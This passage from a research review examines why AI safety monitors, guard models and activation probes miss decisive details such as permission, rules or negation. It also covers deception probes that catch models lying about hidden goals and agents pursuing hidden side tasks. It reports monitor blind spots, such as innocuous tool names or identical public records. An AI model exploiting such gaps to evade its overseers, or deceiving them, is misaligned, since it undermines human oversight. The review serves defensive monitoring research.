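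Adjusting the threshold can't help when a score ranks pairs no better than chance. But it did help on TraceSafe's full test set, which includes many other kinds of alteration. At its released setting, Qwen3Guard-4B caught less than 1% of the unsafe logs in that set. A better threshold raised its macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores on safe and unsafe logs) from 34.7 to 64.9.

Jiao and Anderson then looked for the same distinction inside the models. At each layer they took the activations at the last token of every log and computed the direction from the average safe log to the average unsafe one:

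v = (mean of unsafe − mean of safe) / ‖mean of unsafe − mean of safe‖

The internal score of a new log with activations h is the projection v · h. Pairs were scored by five-fold cross-validation, with v estimated on four fifths of the pairs and tested on the remaining fifth. Rank accuracy reached 0.94 inside the guards and 0.98 inside the general-purpose models they were built from. Accuracy peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the last layer, which produces the guard's answer.

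A placebo edit makes this more convincing. The researchers damaged the description of a tool that the agent never called, choosing one of similar length and position in the list. At the best layer of Qwen3-4B, the results were:

| Comparison | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|
| Damaged description of the called tool, against the original | 0.981 |
| Damaged description of an unused tool, against the original | 0.544 |
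| Damaged description of the called tool, against the unused one | 0.956 |

The direction responds almost only when the damage to the tool list concerns the tool in use, so the model must have connected the call with the tool's description.

The comparison favored the readout, though, because it had labels for about 144 pairs with exactly this kind of edit and the guards had none. The readout's success shows that the activations contain the distinction, but not that the guard had internally classified the call as unsafe and then output a different verdict. On the harmful-content pairs, the same method peaked at only 0.733 in Qwen3-4B, perhaps because those pairs vary much more, and a single direction is easier to find when every edit removes the same sort of information.

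The directions for the two kinds of risk were almost at right angles, so a probe trained on harmful content may well miss unsafe tool use. A further check on another benchmark, ATBench, is weaker evidence for this. Readouts scored an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78 on their own kind of risk and only 0.30 to 0.37 on the other, but the researchers had first removed the direction that separates all unsafe logs from safe ones. If they computed that direction as a difference of averages, as they did elsewhere, removing it necessarily put the two unsafe groups on opposite sides of the safe logs, so a readout for one would score below chance on the other by construction. Jiao and Anderson went on to build a detector from such internal readouts.

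### Is the edited call really unsafe?

Removing words from a tool's description doesn't change what the tool does. The login tool still takes a username and a password, and if the agent puts each in the right place, nobody is harmed. Jiao and Anderson acknowledge that nobody reran the logs after the edits, so "unsafe" means that a hazard defined by TraceSafe is present, not that anyone observed a failure. In half of the pairs, the edit removes only the types and default values of the inputs. A careful human judge might consider many of those calls safe, and a guard that kept its verdict would then be right.

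The argument for the label is that an agent that can't identify an input should stop and check before sending it a password, even if its guess would have been correct. That is a reasonable standard for judging decisions, but it doesn't fit these logs well. TraceSafe started from a safe log and damaged the description afterwards, so no agent made that decision after seeing the damaged description.

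These pairs are therefore weak evidence that the three guards gave wrong verdicts, but much better evidence that a guard's answer can omit a distinction that its activations contain. To show that a guard misses real danger, a test needs an edit that everyone agrees affects safety. Withdrawing the user's permission is a good candidate.

### Identical calls in harmful and harmless tasks

Demirkiran and Ernstberger found some evidence of this kind in existing data. They searched 731 recorded steps derived from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks and harmless counterparts, for calls with the same tool name and arguments. In 16 groups, totaling 69 steps, the same call appeared in both unsafe and safe contexts.

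TS-Guard gave the unsafe contexts an average score of 0.922 and the safe ones 0.413. The unsafe average was higher in 11 groups, equal in five and lower in none. Six hosted models from OpenAI and Anthropic, prompted to act as guards, also scored the unsafe contexts higher on average. None of these guards could have scored the unsafe contexts higher using only the call.

It is less clear which clues the guards used. Each step in this dataset is labeled "unsafe" if it comes from a harmful task and "safe" if it comes from a harmless one, so the wording of the request may be enough to predict the label. Harmful tasks also have more recorded steps, an average of 7.3 compared with 1.7 for harmless tasks. A guard could use either clue without checking whether the user had authorized the call, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger don't claim that authorization explains the difference. Jiao and Anderson's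 results make it quite plausible that the guards used the wording, since the guards they tested were better at recognizing harmful content.

In the five tied groups, TS-Guard gave the harmless calls the same high score as the harmful ones. If the maximum score is 1, those groups must have averaged at least 0.75 for the average over all 16 groups to be 0.922. This kind of excessive invariance blocks legitimate work.

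### Changing only the permission

In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) designed a test in which only authorization varies. Each of the 50 scenarios fixes the policy and the complete operation, including the amount and the recipient, and supplies four versions of the evidence, two that permit the operation and two that forbid it. For example, a refund might be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after someone revokes it. Three people with security experience labelled the 200 cases independently, and all three agreed on 186.

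The researchers ran eight guard configurations on 160 of the cases, half of which involved forbidden operations. Qwen3.5-27B with thinking and GPT-OSS Safeguard got all 160 right. Qwen3.5-9B, Granite Guardian and the NeMo Guardrails self-check each allowed 6 to 17 forbidden operations and denied 8 to 15 permitted ones. Nemotron allowed 58 of the 80 forbidden operations even though its prompt contained the authorization policy.

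Qwen3Guard allowed all 80 permitted operations and 72 of the forbidden ones. Jing and colleagues included it as a control because it judges text against a fixed list of harmful content, which doesn't include unauthorized refunds. Its result is a reason to be cautious about using a content filter to supervise an agent, but it is weak evidence about whether a guard designed to follow permissions can do so.

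The two perfect scores show that current open models can pass a well-made invariance test, though the test may have been easy. On a second set of 1,215 requests from access-control software, Qwen3.5-27B was right on 99.1%. Its only wrong approval let a user view a root folder because he owned a document inside it. GPT-OSS Safeguard fell to 84.2%, mainly because it denied 174 of 767 permitted requests. Few requests in this second set form matched pairs, so these figures measure accuracy more than invariance.

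When Jing and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-9B for a structured review, with findings and supporting evidence, formatting errors made 117 to 124 of its 160 answers unusable. The system blocked the operation whenever that happened, so an auditor who counted blocked operations would have credited the guard with catching forbidden actions that it had never judged.

In all of these cases, the guard received the relevant evidence in a short text. In a real log, a monitor would have to find the evidence first, which may be harder than judging it. *DEPUTYBENCH* (2026) tested agents, not monitors, on tasks that come in authorized and unauthorized versions. The best of 11 configurations, which included versions of Gemini 4 and GPT 6.2, succeeded on both versions in 59.8% of pairs. Most violations happened before the agent reached a decision, typically because it read a protected record before checking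 whether it was allowed to. On a set of 12 tasks, four models succeeded on both versions in 30.6% to 86.1% of pairs. When they were told which checks to make, but not the results, all four reached at least 97.2%. If monitors resemble agents in this respect, tests that give them the evidence will overstate how well they perform on real logs.

A model's decision to act can also depend more on the subject of a request than on whether the user has permission. In *SudoBench* (2026), another test of agents, models that had no information about authorization carried out both the authorized and the unauthorized request in 55.2% of pairs. Full information reduced that to 13.6%. But the share of pairs in which they carried out neither request stayed at 34% to 37%, and models sometimes cited only the sensitivity of the material, such as personnel data, when refusing users who had permission.

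### What compliance probes read

The audit by Sadhu and colleagues, cited earlier for its tests of guard models, suggests that an activation probe is not well placed to do better, despite how much Jiao and Anderson recovered from activations. Its probe for regulatory violations also uses a difference of averages, between texts that comply with a rule and texts that break it. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.952 on Llama-3.2-1B, with cases from 20 regulatory fields.

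They then changed the rule in the text and rebuilt the probe from scratch. The AUROC was 0.955 whether the text had no rule, a shuffled rule or a rule from an unrelated field. It fell to 0.563 when they kept the rule and removed the scenario. Probes on larger models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, were similarly insensitive to the rule.

This alone doesn't prove that the probe can't use a rule, because the scenarios in that dataset are almost enough to predict the answer. A simple model that weighs the words in the text scored 0.931 without the rule. Stronger evidence comes from the crossed groups of two rules and two scenarios described earlier, where the existing probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54. Retraining on the crossed cases helped a little. The best probe, a small neural network reading Qwen3-8B's activations, scored 0.670 and got all four verdicts right in 11% of groups, compared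 with 6.25% by chance.

So nearly the same technique scores 0.98 on tool-description pairs and close to chance on crossed rules. This is probably because every edit to a tool description removes information, which may shift the activations in roughly the same direction each time. The crossed groups have no such shift, because each rule makes one scenario a violation and the other acceptable. A linear probe could succeed on them only if the model had already compared the account balance with the rule's limit by the last token. Llama-3.1-8B could usually make that comparison when it wrote out its reasoning, but it apparently doesn't do so reliably in a single pass.

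The activations do contain some information about rules. Sadhu and colleagues could tell from them whether a rule was on the same topic as the scenario, with a score of 0.90, but that information didn't affect the verdict. They also built a probe from examples in which only the rule varied, to try to force it to use the rule. It scored 0.605, and deleting the rule still made no difference.

### Harmful-intent probes and alarming words

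Probes that look for dangerous requests can fail in a similar way, except that they respond to vocabulary instead of the scenario. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) studied probes on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma-2-9B. These probes score a conversation token by token and are meant to stop requests for help with biological or chemical weapons.

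The probes failed most clearly on conversations about *Plague Inc.*, a game in which the player spreads a disease around the world. Users had asked a chatbot how to progress in the game, and most of the probes flagged these conversations as harmful. A novelist who wanted a believable name for an invented disease also set off an existing type of probe by suggesting "Neo-Ebola".

He et al. attribute this to how the probes combine their scores. The usual methods give most of the weight to the few highest-scoring passages, so one alarming term can determine the verdict. The simplest method takes the highest score anywhere in the conversation, which later sentences can't lower. For example, if a user mentions a deadly virus and then explains that it is for a game, the probe keeps the high score from the first mention even though the explanation changes the correct verdict.

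To measure the problem, they combined 64 dangerous terms with 12 innocent contexts, such as crossword clues, translations and corrections of typing errors. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the prompts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 removed any that looked slightly suspicious, which left 448. Every probe did worse on these than on ordinary test data, including the one He and colleagues designed to require several suspicious passages. A classifier fine-tuned from a whole language model got worse by a comparable amount, so the weakness isn't limited to small probes. The test gives no flip rate because the prompts have no matching dangerous versions. Overall, the probes still separated harmful from harmless text well.

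### Deception probes after the deception is gone

A deception probe is supposed to detect when a model is trying to mislead someone. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested two such probes on false statements that nobody intended as lies. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained the probes on Llama-3.3-70B. In one test, called the recital test, the model plays an actor rehearsing a scene and repeats the line "My grandmother had urgent surgery last week." In the original training scenarios, lines like this were real attempts to deceive a teacher or a manager.

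Both probes flagged between 87% and 100% of the harmless responses in four of the tests: recital, sarcasm, a game of "wrong answers only", and counterfactual statements. They flagged fewer than 36% when the model translated or paraphrased someone else's lie, or spoke as an alien newly arrived on Earth. When the model played a medieval peasant, one probe flagged 96% and the other 4%.

The recital result is close to a pure case of excessive invariance, since the words are the same and only their purpose has changed. The other results are harder to interpret. The good result with the alien may be partly because its answers were true, as in the published example, where it correctly names Russia as the largest country. The translation result shows that the probes don't fire on every false sentence. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the probes respond to role-play, factual errors or text about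 deception, and caution that other probes and models may behave differently.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) concludes, on the contrary, that deception probes detect the intent to deceive and not the content of the text. Its main evidence is that the choice of system prompt accounts for 70.6% of the variation in probe performance, and the choice of training data for only 2.5%. But a probe that had learned the style or framing of an instruction would also depend heavily on the prompt. The stress tests are more direct evidence, because they remove the intent and check whether the probe's output changes.

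The best evidence in favour of deception probes is newer and comes from larger models. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 163,016 transcripts, most of which end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" The reply "Yes" is true only if the earlier answer was honest, so the probe can't learn the label from the reply alone. They then compared two models that both denied having a certain hidden goal, though only one of them had it. A probe on the activations separated the lies from the honest denials with an AUROC of 0.995. A monitor reading only the text couldn't do this, because the denials matched.

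That comparison used only two models, so any constant difference between their activations could produce a high score if it happened to point in the right direction. The probes also distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals, with an AUROC of 0.997 in the best case, which makes that explanation less likely.

The same approach worked on agents. After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". In 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena, where some agents pursue a hidden side task, the best probe scored 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest monitor that read only the agent's actions. The probe had an advantage because the model's activations could reflect the hidden instruction, which the text monitor never received. But steps before the agent began its side task counted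 as honest, so detecting the instruction alone would not have produced a near-perfect score.

Hollinsworth and colleagues designed their probes to detect statements that the model believes to be false, whatever their purpose. The probes might therefore flag even an actor's lines. If an agent openly made an unauthorized payment and truthfully reported it, there would be no false statement for them to detect.

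## Why do trained classifiers ignore meaning?

Classifiers ignore meaning mainly because training rewards them for using anything that predicts the label, and the detail that decides the right verdict is rarely the easiest thing to use. Sometimes the monitor never receives that detail. In the backup example, the monitor can lose the difference between a routine deletion and a disastrous one at three points. Its input may leave out the copy command. It may receive the whole log but turn it into nearly the same internal numbers whichever command came first. Or the internal numbers may differ clearly, but the step that turns them into a verdict may give the difference no weight.

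### The detail never reaches the monitor

According to the data-processing inequality in information theory, processing a signal can't add information about its source. So if a safe situation and a dangerous one produce identical input, no monitor can use that input to tell them apart.

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked an assistant for the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and answered that they didn't contain enough information to determine the cost. That answer would be correct if the passages didn't mention cost, but one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge found nothing wrong in three separate runs when it read only the answer, but flagged the answer when it also had the passages.

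Kumar and colleagues call a judge "blind" if it sees only the output, and "informed" if it also sees the material that the output had to be consistent with. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both ways on 1,100 claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of unsupported claims that a judge flags and the share of supported claims that it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5. The blind judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587, and the informed ones between 0.775 and 0.795. Even the cheapest model did far better with the document than the most expensive model did without it, though the most expensive cost 10 to 17 times as much. Blind judges can still draw on general knowledge, which is probably why they did slightly better than chance.

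A blind judge can reject most sentences, whether or not they are faulty. Without the original article, the blind Gemini judge flagged 93% of the faulty sentences from news summaries and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it flagged 84% and 31%.

Kumar and colleagues work at a company, Hosho. Most of the quantitative predictions they derived from their theory failed. Of the 81 they wrote down in advance and tested, 32 met the bar they had set. The gap between blind and informed judges held up, and it doesn't depend on the rest of the theory. But Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that three judges with similar blind scores don't establish a ceiling for blind judges in general.

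*Post-Audit Mirage* (2026) constructs 272 pairs of agent updates, one safe and one harmful, that leave identical public records. Nine monitoring rules that used only those records made the same decisions about both updates in every pair. The benchmark's construction guarantees this result, so it illustrates the limit of such rules but doesn't measure how often real records fail to distinguish safe updates from harmful ones. The paper's own monitor returns "cannot determine" while an update could still be either safe or harmful, instead of guessing.

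Extra input doesn't always solve the problem. When Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the source material, its balanced accuracy rose only from 0.614 to 0.639 on a set of dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents. On the news summaries, adding a correct human-written summary next to the article lowered balanced accuracy from 0.769 to 0.618. The judge still had the whole article, so missing input can't explain that drop.

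### The detail drops out of the representation

An ordinary image classifier reduces a picture made of many thousands of numbers to a few class scores, and it is hard to find out what it discarded. Jacobsen and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2018 paper by building a network in which every step can be reversed. Its output z has as many numbers as the picture. The first part, z_s, contains the class scores, one for each of the 1,000 categories in ImageNet, a standard image collection. The rest, z_n, is not used to classify the picture. The network's top guess was wrong on 29.5% of ImageNet pictures, about the same as the 28.7% for VGG19, an ordinary network, but worse than the 24.7% for ResNet-50.

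They ran two pictures, A and B, through the network. Then they combined z_s from A with z_n from B and ran the network backwards to get a new picture:

x_new = F⁻¹(z_s from A, z_n from B)

Here F is the network. The new picture must have exactly the same 1,000 class scores as A, because it has A's z_s, so the experiment tests how the picture looks. The new pictures looked like B. If z_s held everything that identifies the object, swapping z_n would have changed only things like style or background, and A's object would still have been visible. One could therefore combine almost any visible content with any set of scores.

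ResNet-152, an ordinary network, can't run backwards, so researchers adjusted a picture in small steps until the network's scores for it nearly matched those for a different picture. ResNet-152 failed in the same way.

Jacobsen and colleagues also trained a second classifier on handwritten digits, using only z_n, the numbers that the network ignored. It misread 0.34% of the test digits, compared with 0.39% for the network's own scores, so z_n was enough to identify nearly every digit. The network loses no information until the last step, which keeps z_s and discards z_n. After that, no threshold or later program can recover the discarded information from the scores.

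### Why training allows it

The explanation uses mutual information, written I(y;x), which measures in bits how much x reveals about the label y. Because the network is reversible, z_s and z_n together reveal exactly as much about the label as the picture does, and that total splits into two parts:

I(y;x) = I(y;z_s) + I(y;z_n|z_s)

The first part is the information about the label that the scores contain, and the second is the further information about it that the unused numbers contain. Developers usually train classifiers with cross-entropy, a loss that penalizes the classifier for giving the correct label a low probability. Training with this loss increases only the first part.

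Suppose half of the instructions in a monitor's training set are dangerous, so the label carries 1 bit of information. By coincidence, every dangerous instruction uses the verb "wipe" and every safe one uses "delete". The order of copying and deleting also predicts the label perfectly. Either feature alone provides the full bit, so the other adds no information about the label. If z_s holds the verb and z_n contains the order, then I(y;z_s) = 1 and I(y;z_n|z_s) = 0. The monitor can reach the minimum loss using only the verb, so learning about the order wouldn't lower the loss further.

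An auditor then writes a minimal pair that uses "delete" in both members. Only the order determines which label is correct, but the monitor relies on the verb, so it gives both members the same verdict. It made no errors in training, and more examples of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

Jacobsen and colleagues tested this prediction by adding a clue to pictures of handwritten digits. In one version, the position of a single pixel at the edge of the picture gave away the digit. An ordinary ResNet made no errors on the training data, but it misread 73.8% of the digits once the pixel was gone. In another version the clue was the texture of the background. When the textures no longer matched the digits, the error rate was 87.8%, close to the 90% expected from guessing among ten digits. The digits themselves were still perfectly legible. (The paper also proposes a modified loss that penalizes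 the network for leaving label information in z_n.)

The argument shows only that cross-entropy doesn't reward a classifier for using every relevant feature. A classifier may still use several, and the equation doesn't predict which one it will use when two are equally informative.

### Do language models lose the detail too?

Most current monitors run on language models, which probably don't completely erase any detail of their input. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard decoder-only transformers, the design behind most chatbots, two different prompts almost surely produce different activations at the last token. Exceptions exist, but a randomly initialized model has zero probability of becoming one during ordinary training. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, which found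 no two prompts with the same activations. Storing activations at low precision could break the guarantee.

So "after" and "before" will nearly always give a probe different numbers, but the probe may not be able to use the difference. In Sadhu and colleagues' compliance tests, for example, changing the rule's limit or the account balance must have changed the activations, but the probes still failed, apparently because the model hadn't compared the limit with the balance.

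*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) finds that a single direction in the activations of Llama-3.1-8B roughly separates phrases that contain "not" from the same phrases without it, starting in the early layers. If a monitor built on a similar model ignores "not", the cause is probably in a later step.

The evidence is less reassuring for text encoders, the smaller models behind many lightweight filters, which turn a sentence into a list of numbers called an embedding. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) notes that encoders give "I go to school" and "I do not go to school" very similar embeddings, and *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) reports the same problem in most general-purpose embedding models. *The Sound of Absence* (2026) measures it in two models that match sounds to descriptions. Both models place a negated description at least as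 close to its opposite as to a paraphrase. In one, WAVE-7B, adding or removing a negation had only 12% of the effect of naming a different sound.

*Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studied models that match pictures to text and found that adding "not" moves the embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. The paper concludes that the embedding does contain the negation and that the problem is comparing embeddings by overall similarity, which mixes the negation with everything else. Ranking pictures by the "not" direction alone gave an AUROC of 0.70, so the signal was usable but not strong. None of these four papers tested a monitor, but they suggest that a filter based on similarity to known bad examples would have trouble telling "you are not an idiot" from an insult.

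### The detail is present but the verdict ignores it

Shortcut learning is the tendency of a trained model to rely on an easy feature that usually predicts the label instead of the feature that determines it. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) explains this tendency by how reliably a feature predicts the label and how easily the network can extract it from the input. A network may rely on an easy feature even when a harder one predicts the label better. Training against oversensitivity can create a related problem by favouring features that stay the same even when the correct label changes.

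*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar, 2026) describes the same trade-off as a problem of compression. A learner looks for the shortest total description, which includes its rule and a correction for every example that the rule gets wrong. As a made-up example, suppose that a rule about the order of copying and deleting takes 50 more bits to describe than a rule about the verb. If the verb misleads once in 1,000 examples and each correction takes 10 bits, the verb rule needs an average of 0.01 bits of corrections per example. After 5,000 examples, those corrections add up to the 50 bits saved by using the simpler rule, and beyond that point the rule about order gives the shorter total. If the verb never misleads in training, the verb rule gives the shorter total however many examples there are. Kasetty and colleagues found that neural networks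 switched features in the order their theory predicts, on a partly artificial benchmark.

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the features it should use. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) studied image classifiers that relied on misleading clues such as the background. Their internal layers had also learned the features of the object itself, but the last layer gave too much weight to the misleading clues. Retraining only that layer, on data where the clues no longer predicted the label, removed much of this reliance. *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2022) found that a more elaborate training method worked mostly by improving the last layer's weights rather than the internal features.

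Retraining a classifier's last layer can't always correct its reliance on a shortcut. According to *Freeze then Train* (2022), ordinary training learns the meaningful feature well only if that feature predicts the label much more cleanly than the shortcut does. A monitor's training data could easily fail that condition. If annotators often disagree about whether an action had permission, but alarming words match their labels almost perfectly, the network may learn very little about permission, and retraining the last layer won't fix that.

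Guard models can pick up shortcuts from the way developers collect training data. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found that every refusal among the responses to harmful prompts in a widely used training set was labelled "unharmful". A guard trained on such data can learn to treat the language of refusal as proof that a response is harmless. Guards trained on a more varied dataset had much less of this problem. Feng and colleagues also reduced it in existing guards, without retraining, by suppressing a small number of internal components. Those guards must therefore already have contained enough information to classify many of the cases they had got wrong. The shortcut makes guards oversensitive to refusal language, but it could also make them too invariant to what comes after the refusal.

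Activation probes learn shortcuts in the same way. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on activations from Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B to separate malicious prompts from ordinary ones. They then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of the malicious prompts but keep the sentence structure, so a question about making a bomb became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified 63% to 92% of the edited prompts as malicious, depending on the model and the datasets. When GPT-4o also changed the phrasing of these harmless prompts, the probes classified 83% to 100% of them correctly.

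The probes learned to recognize malicious prompts by their form, which was probably unintended. The malicious and ordinary examples in the training data came from separate collections with different styles, and a simple classifier that counts words and short phrases did nearly as well as the probes on the original data. Wang and colleagues therefore identified a feature that the probes relied on. They didn't train a probe on matched pairs of prompts, such as one about a bomb and one about bread, so their experiment doesn't show whether the activations also contained a better feature.

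### Judges whose activations do better than their verdicts

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, looked for information in judges' activations that their verdicts don't use. They tested 50 open-weight judges on a benchmark of paired answers in which the better-looking answer is the worse one. The judges' verdicts agreed with human labels only 45.6% of the time, even after averaging over both orders of the answers. Probes trained on the same judges' activations agreed 84.6% of the time.

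Part of that gap comes from a shortcut in the benchmark. The worse answers tend to be longer, and always choosing the shorter one scores 79.9%. After Mukherjee and Sitaram removed the influence of length and eight other surface features, the probes scored 68.6%, compared with 50.7% for probes trained on shuffled labels. The 68.6% figure is the better estimate of what the judges represented but didn't use. The probes were also trained on human labels for the same benchmark, an advantage the judges lacked.

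On two tasks where the judge scored one answer at a time against a rubric, the probes did no better than the judges' own scores. Many of the failures to notice a wrong dose or a reversed criterion came from this kind of grading, so those judges may have no correct internal verdict for a probe to read. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found a similar problem in guards. Qwen3Guard treats blunt wording as a sign of harm, and its internal measure of harm also shifts with the wording, so reading that measure directly would repeat the guard's mistake.

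Post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, can repair or damage the link between what a model represents and what it answers. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six open-weight models before and after post-training. In every model, probes could tell almost perfectly whether statements with and without "not" were true, but several of the raw models' answers didn't reflect this. Post-training fixed those answers. On a different task, judging whether a person or an AI had written a German text, the probes also did well, but post-training made the answers worse on average. So a developer who turns a language model into a judge can't assume that general assistant training has connected the relevant detail to the verdict.

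### A coding test with the same pattern

*Small Edits, Big Consequences* (Ismailov and Asanova, July 2025) shows how an easy clue can compete with one decisive word, though it tested code generators, not monitors. The study asked six models to solve 50 well-known programming problems that had been edited one word at a time, for example from "max" to "min", with up to ten edits in succession. The models were GPT-4.1, o4-mini-high, Claude Sonnet 4 with and without thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

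Ismailov and Asanova ran the resulting programs on the *original* problem's tests. They counted programs that failed as having adapted to the edit, while those that passed had presumably reused the familiar solution. When the function kept its descriptive name, 46% of programs passed, and replacing it with a meaningless name lowered that to 34%. The new name gave the models no more information about the task, and the edited word was in the prompt both times. If more programs really did adapt, the models had been able to use that word all along but had followed the name instead.

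There are several reasons to treat the numbers cautiously. A program can fail the old tests because it is wrong, and the models failed about 8% to 15% of the problems before any edits. Hiding the name may also have made the problems harder in general. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect, since the gap in its step-by-step results is only 3 to 6 percentage points. Finally, the name can contradict the edited text. If a function is still called "maxProfit" but the description now specifies the minimum, it isn't obvious which one the programmer wants.

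Similarly, a monitor that relied on tool names might approve an agent's call to a tool named "safe_cleanup" even if the call's arguments would delete the only backup. In Demirkiran and Ernstberger's audit, disguising tool names changed how often Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked agents' actions but hardly affected GPT-5.6 Luna.

### How to tell the causes apart

An auditor can check for missing input by comparing the exact inputs the monitor receives for a minimal pair, after any shortening of long texts. If the inputs are identical, the monitor isn't at fault. If they differ, the auditor can train a probe on the monitor's activations for some pairs and test it on others, with placebo edits as a control. Jiao and Anderson's matched tool-use pairs are the clearest case of such a probe finding a detail that the guards' answers missed.

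A failed probe is harder to interpret, because the detail might be absent or might be present in a form that a simple probe can't use. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model uses the detail, because a model can represent something that plays no part in its behaviour, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) stresses. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore separate three claims: a probe can read the information, changing the activations changes the verdict, and the judge used the information to reach its verdict. They establish the first two and make no claim about the third.

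Researchers often test whether a monitor uses a detail by copying activations from one input's run into another's. This works poorly when the monitor wrongly gives both inputs in a pair the same verdict, because exchanging their complete sets of activations doesn't change the verdict. Laubrock instead exchanged activations between the raw and post-trained versions of a model, one of which handled negation better, and could then locate the improvement. By the middle layers, it was mostly in the activations at the positions after the statement. Researchers can also push the activations further along the direction that separates the pair. If this changes the verdict but an equal push in a random direction doesn't, the monitor uses the detail but gives it too little weight.

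### Which cause fits which monitor

Missing input best explains why guards that never receive the policy fail, as Llama Guard 3 did in the tests on financial rules. It also explains many of the ties in medical grading, where the grader had no criterion that covered the error.

Small filters built on text encoders are the most likely to lose details of meaning in their representations, which could explain why Perspective gives negated insults high scores. But Perspective could also be using offensive words as a shortcut, and outsiders can't examine its activations to tell which explanation is right.

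LPG-4B, the guard that kept its verdict when a rule reversed, is a mixed case. It had usually located the right rule but probably hadn't applied it to the facts. Step-by-step reasoning with Llama-3.1-8B succeeded on the same cases, which supports this explanation. A better readout wouldn't help LPG-4B if the model never computed the result of applying the rule.

Agent guards that missed damaged tool descriptions are a much better fit for the pattern in which a model represents information but doesn't use it. The same is true of the few cases in which Ghafouri's medical judges mentioned a misreported laboratory value in their explanations but still approved the record.

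An activation probe is the final step that assigns the weights, so its shortcuts come largely from the examples its developers chose. The cause is still unclear for process reward models. Training a probe on pairs of solutions with and without a false assumption would help show whether Skywork's model fails to detect the assumption or detects it but barely lowers the score.

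## Does training against oversensitivity make the problem worse?

Training against oversensitivity can make excessive invariance worse. It teaches a model to keep its verdict the same across some range of edits. If that range includes edits that change the right verdict, the model learns to ignore those too. Researchers have measured this effect in classifiers of handwritten digits and in small language models trained on word swaps. It is less clear whether newer methods that train reward models and guard models on paraphrases do the same harm, because their developers tested them only on edits meant to leave the right verdict unchanged.

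### A radius around every example

The standard remedy for oversensitivity is robust training. For each training example x with label y, the developer considers every change Δ up to some size ε, and penalizes the model f if any of them makes its verdict differ from y. The quantity to minimize is the robust error:

L_ε(f) = average over examples of [ 1 if f(x + Δ) ≠ y for some Δ with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ε, otherwise 0 ]

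The right verdict on the changed input appears nowhere in this formula. The developer simply assumes that it is still y.

Tramèr and colleagues show what goes wrong when that assumption fails. Suppose a developer measures the distance between two instructions by the number of words replaced, added or removed. Changing "after copying it" to "before copying it" takes one edit, while changing it to the harmless rewording "once you have copied it" takes four. With ε below 4, training does nothing to stop the monitor from changing its verdict on the harmless rewording. With ε at 1 or above, training penalizes the monitor for responding to "before". No choice of ε avoids both problems, and with ε from 1 to 3, both occur.

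The paper calls this distance–oracle misalignment. A distance is *aligned* with the oracle O if, for every input x, all inputs with the same right verdict as x are closer to x than any input with a different one:

if O(x₁) = O(x) and O(x₂) ≠ O(x), then dist(x, x₁) < dist(x, x₂)

Counting words doesn't meet this condition, and neither do the usual measures of distance between images. In one example, an edit that replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple is exactly as large as random noise that leaves the bird intact.

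A better distance would solve the problem, but according to Lemma 4 of the paper, building an aligned distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. Given an aligned distance, a nearest-neighbour classifier needs only one labelled example of each class. It gives every new input the label of the nearest example, which is always the right label. A perfect monitor would therefore need only one safe instruction and one dangerous one as examples. Conversely, anyone with a perfect classifier can build an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if they get the same verdict and 1 if they don't.

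The lemma is correct, but its standard for an aligned distance is very high. Such a distance has to place "Book me a flight to Oslo" closer to the "after" instruction than the "before" instruction is, because the flight request and the "after" instruction are both safe. Robust training needs only a set of edits to each example that don't change the correct verdict, and the set can leave out many harmless edits. Training with too large an ε penalizes correct verdicts, while too small an ε only leaves some rewordings without special training, and the model may handle those well anyway. The lemma shows that no distance is perfectly aligned, but it doesn't establish how much damage an imperfect one does.

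### Handwritten digits

Tramèr and colleagues measured the damage on MNIST, a collection of small pictures of handwritten digits. They chose it because it was the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to withstand large changes to an image.

The researchers' program starts with a picture of a digit, such as an 8. It searches the training pictures of other digits for the one most similar to that 8, allowing for small rotations, shifts and changes of size. It then alters the 8 to look more like the picture it found. The researchers used two distances. The ℓ0 distance counts the pixels that changed, and the ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They generated 100 examples for each distance and also made some by hand in an image editor.

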